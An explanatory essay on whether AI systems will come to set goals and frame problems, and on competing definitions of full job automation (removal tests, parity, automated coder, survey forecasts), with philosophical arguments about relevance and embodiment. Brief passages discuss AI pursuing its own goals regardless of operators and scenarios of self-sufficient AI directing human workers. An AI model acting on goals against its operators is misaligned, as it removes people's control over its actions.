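# Whether AI systems will set their own goals, and how to tell when a job has been fully automated

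## Goal, framing and execution as parts of a job

Knowledge work produces mostly information, such as reports, software, designs, legal advice and accounts. Companies have handed a growing part of it to artificial intelligence (AI), at first through chatbots that answered one request at a time, and more recently through agents. An agent is a program that combines a language model with software tools, plans a piece of work and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. People who work with agents often say that the machine does the work while a person decides what is worth doing and how to pose the problem.

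People disagree about whether this division between deciding and doing will last. Some think it is permanent. Dan Shipper, for example, writes in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that a human always sets the frame for the AI's work. Others expect learning systems to take over the deciding as they took over the doing. This disagreement raises two questions. Will AI systems come to set goals and framings themselves, or will people keep supplying them? And what would show that an AI system does all of somebody's job? Both answers depend on the meaning of ordinary words that people use loosely.

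### The terms

A task is a piece of work with a stated result, such as mowing a lawn, translating a letter or writing the report on March sales. A job is everything that others rely on one worker to do, including noticing what needs doing. A school caretaker may have a list of tasks, such as unlocking at seven, emptying the bins and salting the steps when it freezes. But the school also relies on the caretaker to notice problems that aren't on the list, such as a smell of gas, so a caretaker can complete every listed task and still fail at the job.

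A principal is the person or organisation for whom a worker or an AI system acts, such as a homeowner who hires a builder to fix a flooding cellar. The goal is the result the principal wants, in this case a dry cellar. Framing is deciding what the problem is, what is relevant to it and what would count as solving it. Two builders with the same goal can frame the problem differently. One thinks the problem is a worn-out pump, looks only at the pump, and considers the problem solved when a new one runs. The other notices that the water comes only after heavy rain, looks at the gutters and the slope of the garden, and waits for a winter without puddles before considering it solved.

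Execution is carrying out the work once somebody has settled the goal and the framing. Buying, fitting and testing the pump are all execution. This work can be very hard and require a lot of ingenuity about method. A surgeon's repair of a heart valve is execution if a cardiologist has already established that the valve is the problem and what a good repair would achieve.

Own ends are things that an agent, human or artificial, seeks for itself and not because someone assigned them. The builder wants to earn a living, to be home by five, and perhaps to make a neat joint even where a wall will hide it. Having own ends is different from setting goals. A builder who decides, unasked, to clear the gutters has set a goal on the homeowner's behalf, and may have no personal interest in the gutters. An AI system might likewise choose goals for its principal without having ends of its own, though whether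 it could then choose them well is disputed.

A goal can also be a step toward a larger goal. The person installing the new pump aims to get it working, but the owner wants a working pump in order to keep the cellar dry, and may want a dry cellar in order to sell the house. So saying that a person "set the goal" means little without specifying which goal.

### Three levels of seniority

Employers distinguish levels of staff partly by how much of the goal and the framing they let each level decide. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three levels among the company's employees. A newcomer carries out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced employee receives a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and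 designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, typically by asking what the team should build next quarter.

The newcomer receives the goal and the framing and supplies the execution. The employee who investigates the network receives a goal and part of a framing, because whoever gave the instruction had already decided that the slowness matters, that the problem is in the network, and that load has something to do with it. The investigation may show that the network is working properly and that some program is sending every request five times. The work then includes reframing the problem, whether or not anyone asked for it. Someone who plans the next quarter starts with very little, perhaps the company's purpose, a budget and a deadline for deciding.

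Anthropic's assessment of Claude roughly matches the middle level. People still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. On the most open-ended programming work at the company, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of work changes from month to month, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

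One of those sessions began when a routine upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two or three days. Claude did much of the search for the cause, but the engineer hardly needed to state the goal, because everyone at the company wanted the crashes to stop.

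By late 2026 the strongest agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which measures such abilities, had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. The strongest agents also solve some problems that no one had solved before. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0 per cent of them on average.

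The researchers who built that benchmark chose the problems and supplied the context, assumptions and earlier progress for each, which make up a large part of the framing. But Li and colleagues also link the better results to changes in how a model represented the problem, so a model can evidently do some reframing even when people have set the goal.

### Where framing begins

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) draws these lines slightly differently. It uses "value-laden framing" to mean deciding which problems are worth investigating and which moves are promising, so the term covers choosing goals as well as framing in the narrower sense. The paper holds that no current agent frames the problem it is solving.

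*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) draws a related distinction between the skill of implementing something and judgment, in particular the ability to recognise an opportunity to start or improve a process. In its formal model, tools that extend people's mental capacities substitute for implementation skill and may or may not make judgment more valuable.

The narrower sense is useful because, in practice, AI systems can do some parts of a job without being able to do the others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that produced many creative hypotheses at the start of a project. When small experiments and AI reviewers then showed that the results were too weak, the agents needed to reframe the question, redesign an experiment that was too small to detect the effect, or find a stronger test of the same hypothesis.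 Instead, they mostly dealt with minor comments, added qualifications or fell back on less ambitious hypotheses.

Of those three remedies, only the different framing fits the definition of framing used here. A better experiment on the same question is execution, however clever. The researchers themselves disagreed about what to call the failure, which suggests that even with a project's full record, it is hard to tell whether an agent needed a better question or a better method.

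### The cancellation analyst

In an invented example, an analyst at a company that sells monthly subscriptions reports each month on why customers cancel. The company is the principal, and the head of customer retention acts for it. The goal is to lose fewer customers. The analyst inherited the usual framing with the job. In this framing, customers leave because something displeases them, the reasons they tick on an exit form are the evidence, and a good report ranks those reasons and shows how the ranking has changed. Execution is pulling the records from the database, removing duplicates, sorting written comments by topic, making the charts and writing two pages of prose.

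In most months that is enough. Then the company switches to a new card processor, which rejects many cards that the old one accepted. The software closes a customer's account after two failed payments. These customers never decided to leave and never saw the exit form, so the database lists them under "no reason given".

An analyst who executes perfectly will now deliver an accurate report, with price still at the top and a larger remainder than before at the bottom. But most of the new losses are people who did not cancel, so "why do customers cancel?" is now the wrong question. A better question is why the company is losing customers who wanted to stay, and the answer is in payment logs, which have never been part of the monthly report.

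Nobody assigned the task of finding this out, but the head of retention would be disappointed in an analyst who missed it for six months. That reaction is a fair guide to how far a job extends beyond its assigned tasks. The analyst has to notice that the remainder is larger than usual, suspect that this is not chance, think of payments as a possible cause, and decide that the matter is worth delaying the usual report. The analyst may care about the customers, a promotion, or only the salary.

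If the head of retention had asked an AI system whether failed payments explained the rise, and the system had correctly replied that they did, the result would look much the same. But the system would have done only the execution, because the question already contained the framing.

### Why economists study tasks

Labour economists study tasks rather than whole occupations because technology seldom automates an entire occupation. A review by the research organisation Epoch AI notes that technology has transformed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation. The review gives the usual definition of a task, "a unit of work activity that produces output", which can be as small as moving an object or performing a calculation. Researchers therefore take lists of tasks, usually from an American database of occupations called O*NET, and rate how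 well a machine could do each one. Epoch AI finds that many of these ratings blur the important difference between performing a task and helping a worker perform it faster.

Machines may be able to do most tasks and still not be able to do a whole job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as fully automated only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, the chance that they can do a whole job with τ core tasks is β^τ. When β is 90 per cent, that chance is about 35 per cent for a job with ten core tasks and about 12 per cent for a job with twenty. The formula assumes that a job's core tasks are independent of one another. Real jobs tend to bundle similar tasks, and where they do, machines will more often be able to do all of a job or hardly any of it.

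The tasks that remain can also become more valuable. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) explains this with the O-ring model of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one weak step ruins the whole product, making the other steps more reliable raises the return on improving the remaining step.

Autor uses bank tellers as an example. The United States went from about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but this made branches cheaper to run, which, along with deregulation, led banks to open more of them. Tellers also moved from counting cash to selling services. Autor warns against taking the case as typical, and tellers did shrink as a share of all employment.

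Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands over some tasks has more time for the others and may do them better. They argue that indices that simply average how exposed a job's tasks are to automation therefore overstate how many workers it will displace, at least where the quality of one task affects the value of the rest.

None of this guarantees anyone's employment. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may spend the time on strategy and attract more clients. But Gans acknowledges in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there may instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Even so, a firm that needs three lawyers where it once needed ten has not automated the lawyer's job. The remaining three still do the work the machine does not, and the headcount alone doesn't show what that work is.

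Gans also objects to treating a job as a checklist from which one crosses out the exposed tasks, because removing them changes the rest of the job. The cancellation analyst's list could include "notice when the question is wrong", but the analyst doesn't do this as a separate task. If it happens, it happens while the analyst is cleaning the records and wondering why so many have no reason attached. If an AI system does the cleaning, the person still responsible for noticing may see only finished charts. The system handles every record, so it is in a better position than anyone to find the failed payments if it looks beyond the usual headings.

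## Deciding what counts as full automation

Whether an AI system does all of the cancellation analyst's job can depend on how "all" is defined, so the definition has to be chosen first. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing how they define it.

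A vague definition also lets two informed people disagree about whether a system meets it, even if they agree about everything the system can do. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met this definition. Cotra disagreed, and argued in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that the field needed clearer milestones.

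### Taking the people out

Cotra's own milestones use a removal test, which measures how much an activity's output falls when humans are taken out of it. In farming, output would fall by 100 per cent. Yields would probably drop by well over 90 per cent without tractors and harvesters, but if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve.

Let Y(H,A) be the output of humans and AI working together, Y(0,A) the output of the AI once the humans have gone, and Y(H,0) the output of the humans without the AI. Cotra's three thresholds are then:

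- adequacy: Y(0,A) > 0, so the AI produces something by itself
- parity: Y(0,A) > Y(H,0), so losing the AI costs more than losing the humans
- supremacy: Y(0,A) > Y(H,A), so output rises when the humans leave

The formula for parity comes from comparing two losses. Removing the AI reduces output by Y(H,A) − Y(H,0), and removing the humans reduces it by Y(H,A) − Y(0,A). Joint output, Y(H,A), appears in both losses and cancels out. So an activity can reach parity no matter how much output would fall without the humans, as long as it would fall more without the AI.

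Chess programs have reached supremacy. A human partner can still draw against a program by deferring to another program on every move, but then the human contributes nothing and costs money. Adequacy is harder to observe, because no company would hand over its research as soon as AI could barely keep it going. When Cotra wrote, she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there. She expected that large teams of agents working without people would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Her best guess was that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year.

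Earlier in 2026, Cotra had defined the full automation of AI research differently. AI research would count as fully automated if firing all the leading AI company's technical staff slowed its technical progress by less than 25 per cent. In symbols, this means Y(0,A) > 0.75 × Y(H,A). Cotra calls the 25 per cent figure arbitrary, and anyone who wants a stricter or looser milestone can change it.

### A software studio and a bookkeeping office

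Two invented companies show how much these definitions can differ. At a software studio, AI writes code very quickly but often builds the wrong thing unless somebody steers it. At a bookkeeping office, the AI and the bookkeepers can each do nearly everything the other does. The table sets the output of each company's staff and AI together at 100.

| | Together | Humans alone | AI alone | Loss if humans leave | Parity? | Loss under 25%? |
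|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software studio | 100 | 20 | 30 | 70% | Yes | No |
| Bookkeeping office | 100 | 90 | 80 | 20% | No | Yes |

The studio would lose 80 per cent of its output without the AI and 70 per cent without the humans. These losses add up to more than 100 per cent because each side makes the other more productive. At the office, the losses add up to only 30 per cent because whichever side stays can take over most of the work. Both companies have reached adequacy but not supremacy.

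Cotra describes the 25 per cent definition as somewhat more demanding than parity. This is true wherever removing the AI would reduce output by at least a quarter. Humans alone would produce at most 75 per cent of what they and the AI produce together, and an AI that passes the 25 per cent test would produce more than 75 per cent alone. The bookkeeping office is an exception because its AI adds so little to what the bookkeepers can do without it. In AI research, where agents already do a lot of the work, the 25 per cent definition is probably more demanding.

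The loss from removal is the more useful measure for judging whether an AI can replace a worker. An owner who dismissed the studio's human workers because of parity would be left with less than a third of the business. Parity is more useful for comparing the contributions of two workforces, for example to see whether a field now depends more on its computers than on its people.

But a limit of 25 per cent may be too generous for a single job. Suppose 80 per cent of the cancellation analyst's value to the company comes from ordinary monthly reports, and 20 per cent from the rare month when the analyst notices that the question is wrong. An AI system that produced perfect ordinary reports but never noticed when the question was wrong would lose only 20 per cent of that value, so it would pass without doing any of the analyst's framing.

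### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a test of the same form as parity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI an automated coder once the leading developer would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the same milestone "full automation of coding". The invented software studio would meet the definition, even though it would lose 70 per cent of its output if it fired its engineers.

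The gap between the label and the test could be even larger at real companies. To forecast the automated coder, Lifland and colleagues estimate how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI doubled their speed, and that the automated coder would arrive when the speed-up reached about 20 times. At that point, engineers without AI would produce 5 per cent of the code they produce with it. If the company cares only about how much code it gets, it should prefer keeping the AI to keeping the engineers as soon as the AI alone can produce more than that 5 per cent. It could therefore have an automated coder and still lose almost 95 per cent of its output by firing the engineers. To pass the 25 per cent test, the AI alone would have to produce more than 75 per cent of the original output, over 15 times what the engineers could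 produce unaided.

This is a worst case, and an AI that made engineers 20 times faster could probably do far more than 5 alone, though the definition doesn't require it to. The forecasts for the automated coder are therefore forecasts of a preference between two workforces. In August the three forecasters' median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

By November they were writing mostly about a later milestone, which they call a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The AI has to beat the world's best researchers, not just the company's own staff as in the definition of the automated coder. The definition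 still leaves open how much those researchers could add if they could use AI too. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own, different thresholds for automated research.

### Jobs, tasks and a gap of 69 years

Older definitions compare a machine with a human worker. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an employment test, which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Progress toward passing is measured by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ranks this test as more demanding than one in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

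Nilsson's test covers whole jobs, so noticing a smell of gas would count as part of the caretaker's work even if nobody had listed it. The test is also fairly lenient about quality, because the machine only has to be acceptable. The bookkeeping office might well accept 80 instead of 90, and its AI would then pass the test while falling short of parity.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers set a higher standard. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, uses two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents were to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such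 as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

These definitions describe something close to supremacy. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, a company could replace its people one task at a time without losing anything, which neither the studio nor the bookkeeping office could do.

The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of every occupation being automatable until 2116. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were much closer, at 2027 and 2037. The forecasts differ even though the two definitions look nearly equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The formula β^τ from the previous section gives the same answer, because when β is 100 per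 cent the chance of automating a job is 100 per cent, however many core tasks it has.

The gap between the 50 per cent forecasts for every task and for all labour has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they don't know why. The wording and order of the questions may have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" does. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

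Small changes of wording affected the answers elsewhere in the survey. When Grace and colleagues asked in what year machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better than humans, the answer was 17 years away, but it was 34 years away when they named the years and asked for the probabilities.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, treats full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, since companies take decades to adopt some technologies. But the deployment requirement conflicts with the question respondents read, which included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored it.

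Respondents may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks. Someone who believes that a job includes noticing what needs doing, and that no list of tasks captures this, could consistently give a later date for occupations than for tasks. The survey cannot separate that belief from the effect of having just thought about surgeons, so the gap is weak evidence about framing. It is better evidence that a forecast of "full automation" means little unless readers know what question respondents were asked.

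Some researchers deal with the gap by pooling the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, suggests summarising them as a 20 per cent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This conveys the uncertainty better than a single median year, but it hides the distinction between tasks and jobs, which is needed to judge whether the analyst's job has been fully automated.

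Researchers gave all of these answers before AI agents could work for hours without help. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys mentions a further round in 2024, whose results were still to come in October 2025. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

### Counting a share of the work

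Another approach is to call a job automated when AI can do a set percentage of the work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, use a threshold of 80 per cent of a person's current work. Over half of Anthropic's staff expect that AI will be able to do that much of their work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets the threshold at 99 per cent of AI research and development.

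The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet this definition and still be too expensive for anyone to want it as a replacement, because the definition allows it to cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The surveys of Grace and colleagues would not count such a system, since they require machines to be cheaper as well as better.

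The share of the work that machines do doesn't determine how much would get done without people. In a conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that robots may do 99 per cent of a physical task, but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent. If the task is in a mine in Chile, that person has to be at the mine. Without the person, output could be zero. So an activity could be 99 per cent automated by share of work and still fail even the test of adequacy.

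Office work has similar cases. The cancellation analyst may spend only one of 160 hours a month choosing which question to investigate. If an AI system does the rest, a measure based on hours would put automation above 99 per cent. But in the month when the card processor changes, the other 159 hours of work are useful only if the analyst has chosen the right question.

### Whether the AI must have ends of its own

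The definitions so far concern what work gets done and how well, and none requires the AI to have goals of its own. Some people would say this leaves out something essential, because a machine that does the analyst's work flawlessly still doesn't care whether customers leave, and is working for somebody who does.

But this is true of many human analysts too. The company hired the analyst to help it lose fewer customers. The analyst may share that goal or may be working mainly for the salary, and the company doesn't need to know which. An analyst who works only for the salary is still doing the job. A fair test of whether an AI system can replace competent human employees can't include a condition that those employees don't have to meet.

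The company does need the analyst to do framing, and how much depends on the job. A system that replaces the newcomer who fixes a broken export button has to do hardly any, because someone else has already specified the task. Replacing the person who decides what the team should build next quarter takes a great deal of framing, and the system must also choose many intermediate goals. Even that person chooses on behalf of the company and can be wrong about what is good for it. The AI should therefore be required to do as much framing as the particular employee it replaces, and no more.

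The opposing view is that an activity is never fully automated, because a person must still want what it produces. On this view, these chains of service have to end somewhere. The analyst serves the head of retention, who serves the company, which serves its owners, and the owners want something. If nobody at the end wanted the result, it would be hard to say what the output was for, or to measure it, since Y(0,A) has a value only because somebody prefers 80 to 30.

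This is a reasonable point about activities, but it doesn't show that any particular job is safe from automation. The homeowner wanted a dry cellar before hiring the builder, and wanting it was never part of the builder's job. If a robot replaces the builder, the homeowner still wants a dry cellar, and the builder is out of work. In this sense, Shipper's claim that a human always sets the frame could be true of every company with human owners, even one with no human employees.

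A more serious objection is that wanting something can be part of the work. A caretaker who is fond of the school may be the one who smells the gas, and an analyst who fears being blamed for the losses may look harder at the customers who gave no reason. If people notice unassigned problems because they want something, a system without goals of its own might never notice them. This is a claim about what causes people to notice problems, so a judge doesn't need to build it into the definition of full automation. If the claim is right, systems without their own goals will miss failed payments, and a judge will be able to see this in their output. If such a system finds the failed payments anyway, the analyst's job didn't depend on having goals of one's own.

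Part of the job may also move to the principal. Employees often help their employers work out what they want, by questioning an instruction or proposing a different one. If the analyst's replacement only answers questions, the head of retention has to think of them, and so takes over some of the analyst's work of framing the problem. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar division of work among 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and had the AI refine or evaluate it. A removal test that takes out the analyst should therefore count any extra work by the head of retention as part of the loss.

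How far up the chain of command humans are removed also matters. Firing a company's technical staff, as in Cotra's earlier definition, leaves the company in place as a principal. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss the extreme case, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. If every human died, such AI systems would keep the power stations running, mine the materials, make the chips and make more of themselves. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

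If all the people they act for were gone, AI systems could in principle continue to pursue the goals those people had given them, rather than goals of their own, much as an executor carries out the will of someone who has died. But they would need to be able to derive new goals from the original ones as circumstances changed, without anyone to ask.

Cotra also suggests weaker milestones, in which some humans remain and do unskilled physical work while AI directs them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks a society could technically run like this a decade or more before robots could replace the people, although he hopes people would refuse. AI would make all the high-level decisions in such a society, but removing the humans would still stop the mines and cut output severely. A large drop in output when people are removed shows that an activity depends on them, but they may be contributing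 only physical labor.

For the cancellation analyst, the argument from employment gives a usable standard. The system should start with what the analyst had: access to the company's records, a standing request for a monthly report and a general understanding that the company wants to keep its customers. It has done the analyst's job that month if it finds the failed payments and changes the question without a hint from the head of retention, but not if it only delivers an accurate chart with price at the top. This holds whatever the system does or doesn't care about.

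Someone who holds that a person must still want the result can accept both verdicts and agree that the analyst would be unemployed. They would add only that the company's effort to keep its customers is not fully automated as long as the head of retention, or someone more senior, is the one who wants to keep them.

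## Whether setting goals requires a body

To replace the cancellation analyst, an AI system has to find the failed payments without a hint. Several philosophers and biologists doubt that a computer program could do this sort of thing in general, because they think that noticing what matters depends on being alive. None of them defends every step below in exactly this form, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

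1. Setting a goal or framing a problem means selecting what matters from a situation in which almost anything might.
2. Things matter only to a being that has something at stake.
3. Stakes come from having a living body to keep going, and the environment's responses keep them up to date.
4. A model trained on records has no living body, and no environment responds to it.
5. So such a model can't set goals or frame problems. It can only execute within a framing that people have supplied.

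If the argument is right, it applies to every future model of this kind, however capable.

### The problem of relevance

The first premise comes from a technical puzzle. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic, so that a program could work out the results of its actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple case, with one rule for painting an object and another for moving it. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is now in the garden, but it can't prove that the object is still blue unless the programmer adds a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. The programmer also has to add a rule that painting an object doesn't move it. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra rules about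 what actions don't change, or almost 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Logicians have more or less solved this version by finding ways to state once that things stay the same unless there is evidence otherwise. Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. Framing a problem at work is an example, because the analyst has to think of the payment logs when the company keeps thousands of kinds of record.

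Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrates the wider problem with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, has only one task, to fend for itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

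Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that adding more rules would never enable a program to tell which facts are relevant. Marvin Minsky of MIT had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter. Dreyfus (2007) objects in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another description, and so on without end. The descriptions also could not cover every exception. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but in one race the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod.

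Dennett, by contrast, called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", because people also have to work out what is relevant, and nobody could explain how they do it.

### Caring and staying alive

John Haugeland, a philosopher influenced by Dreyfus, thought part of the answer is that people care how things turn out. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, quotes his phrase that computers "don't give a damn". They have no sense of self that experience could enlarge or diminish.

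In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006), Haugeland applies the idea to science. Experiments sometimes produce results that a theory excludes. Someone who didn't care about the conflict would have no reason to resolve it, and so couldn't be a scientist. Sometimes the only way to resolve it is to give up the whole theory, which Haugeland thinks takes a deeper kind of responsibility. The analyst faces a small version of this when more and more customers leave without giving a reason, since someone who didn't care could keep putting them at the bottom of the chart.

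In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) extends this to large language models. Lemelin treats caring and taking responsibility as preconditions of understanding, so a system couldn't understand things first and start caring later.

Dreyfus traced caring to the body, and had already argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that the body plays a role in intelligence. In a classroom, people ignore the chalk dust in the corners but open a window when the room gets too warm. They do this because heat is uncomfortable for bodies like ours and people know from experience what helps, so they don't need to look up a rule about windows.

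Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from living beings' interactions with their surroundings, start with single cells. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds them together, and it dies if it stops. This self-production, called autopoiesis, creates a minimal standard of good and bad. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, although nobody gave the bacterium a goal. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, where they argue that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, and that machines have only the purposes that people impose on them.

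### Whether relevance is beyond computation

Jaeger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms find what is relevant. They say an algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the symbols and the permitted operations. Organisms live in a large world, where the features that might be relevant form no definite set and the relevant ones share no property that a program could search for. A program could try to set its own limits on the search, but finding good limits is another search, which needs limits too. Jaeger and colleagues compare the result to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

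The comparison with Gödel is suggestive at best. A formal system can't prove every truth, but that implies nothing about whether a program will miss failed payments. The regress of searches is also less damaging than it looks, because a program can stop at limits that are good enough. People do the same and often miss things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes with the example of a novice chess player. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how anyone knows where to stop. He was right, but nobody has fully explained how people know this either.

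Jaeger and colleagues concede that algorithms can partly mimic the process, which is a large concession for knowledge work. A simulated rainstorm doesn't water crops, but if a program simulates an analyst and its report names the card processor, the company has a real report it can act on. Jaeger and colleagues can still insist that the simulation will always miss something, but they don't show how much it would miss or whether people would notice.

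Haugeland was more cautious, saying he didn't know whether any argument showed that the relevance problem was unsolvable in principle, but he pointed to a generation of dismal results. One of his examples is the sentence "The box was in the pen". A human translator knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a box won't fit inside a fountain pen, unless the previous sentence was about missing microfilm. Programs of the time had no good way to work out that size was the relevant fact. Language models, which have no bodies, now handle such sentences routinely.

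A defender of the view that setting goals requires a body can answer that the models learned from people who had handled boxes and pens. This is a good answer, but it weakens the argument, because if a system can learn from records what mattered to people with bodies, it doesn't need its own body for that. It may need something else when the world changes and the records go out of date.

### Finished work and a red balloon

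In a May 2026 essay in Every, Dan Shipper argues that models have information only about work that people have already done, while people know what needs doing now. More recent data wouldn't be enough to close this gap, according to Shipper, because a person comes to each situation with continuing wants and concerns that change what they see in it. A model can adopt such a perspective only after somebody has put it into a prompt.

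Shipper expects future systems to choose and change their own framings, but he argues that they will do so to serve a goal, a reward or a measure of progress that somebody has given them. The goal could be as narrow as improving a web page's sales or as broad as finding novel scientific ideas. "The frame is not the framer", he writes. When a model masters one framing, a person is still there to choose the next.

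Shipper contrasts AI systems with a toddler playing with a red balloon. The toddler wants to hold the balloon in front of a fan, poke it with a fork, stuff it out of the window, and see whether anyone laughs. A toddler can't write code or summarise a spreadsheet but "has ends", and doesn't wait for a prompt. Shipper thinks people's position will change only if AI systems come to pursue their own goals regardless of what any operator wants. He thinks developers have little commercial reason to allow this.

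Shipper's version needs less biology than the enactivists' does. It depends on wanting things and being in touch with the present, not on metabolism. But the toddler is an odd model for an employee, because a toddler has ends but could not investigate a company's cancellations. Having ends is therefore clearly not sufficient for framing a problem well at work, and the dispute is over whether it is necessary.

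### A body is one thing and consequences are another

The third premise combines a living body with an environment that responds, and an agent can have either without the other. Suppose a program at the subscription company decides when to retry rejected cards. It tries Monday mornings, then paydays, and keeps doing whatever brings in more payments. The program has no body and can't die, but its environment responds to each attempt and it improves. Now suppose the analyst sends every report to an office that never replies, even to say whether a proposal worked. The analyst has a living body but could go on asking the wrong question for years.

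So an agent may need consequences but not a body. Consequences also seem more useful than a body for the kind of framing the analyst does. Hunger and cold don't draw anyone's attention to a card processor, but remembering a month when an odd remainder turned out to matter might. Some enactivists allow for part of this. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes human action as guided by goals beyond biological values, and a person's sense of agency as based on a mesh of habits. Dennett's R1 has a body and a battery to protect, but it still overlooks the bomb.

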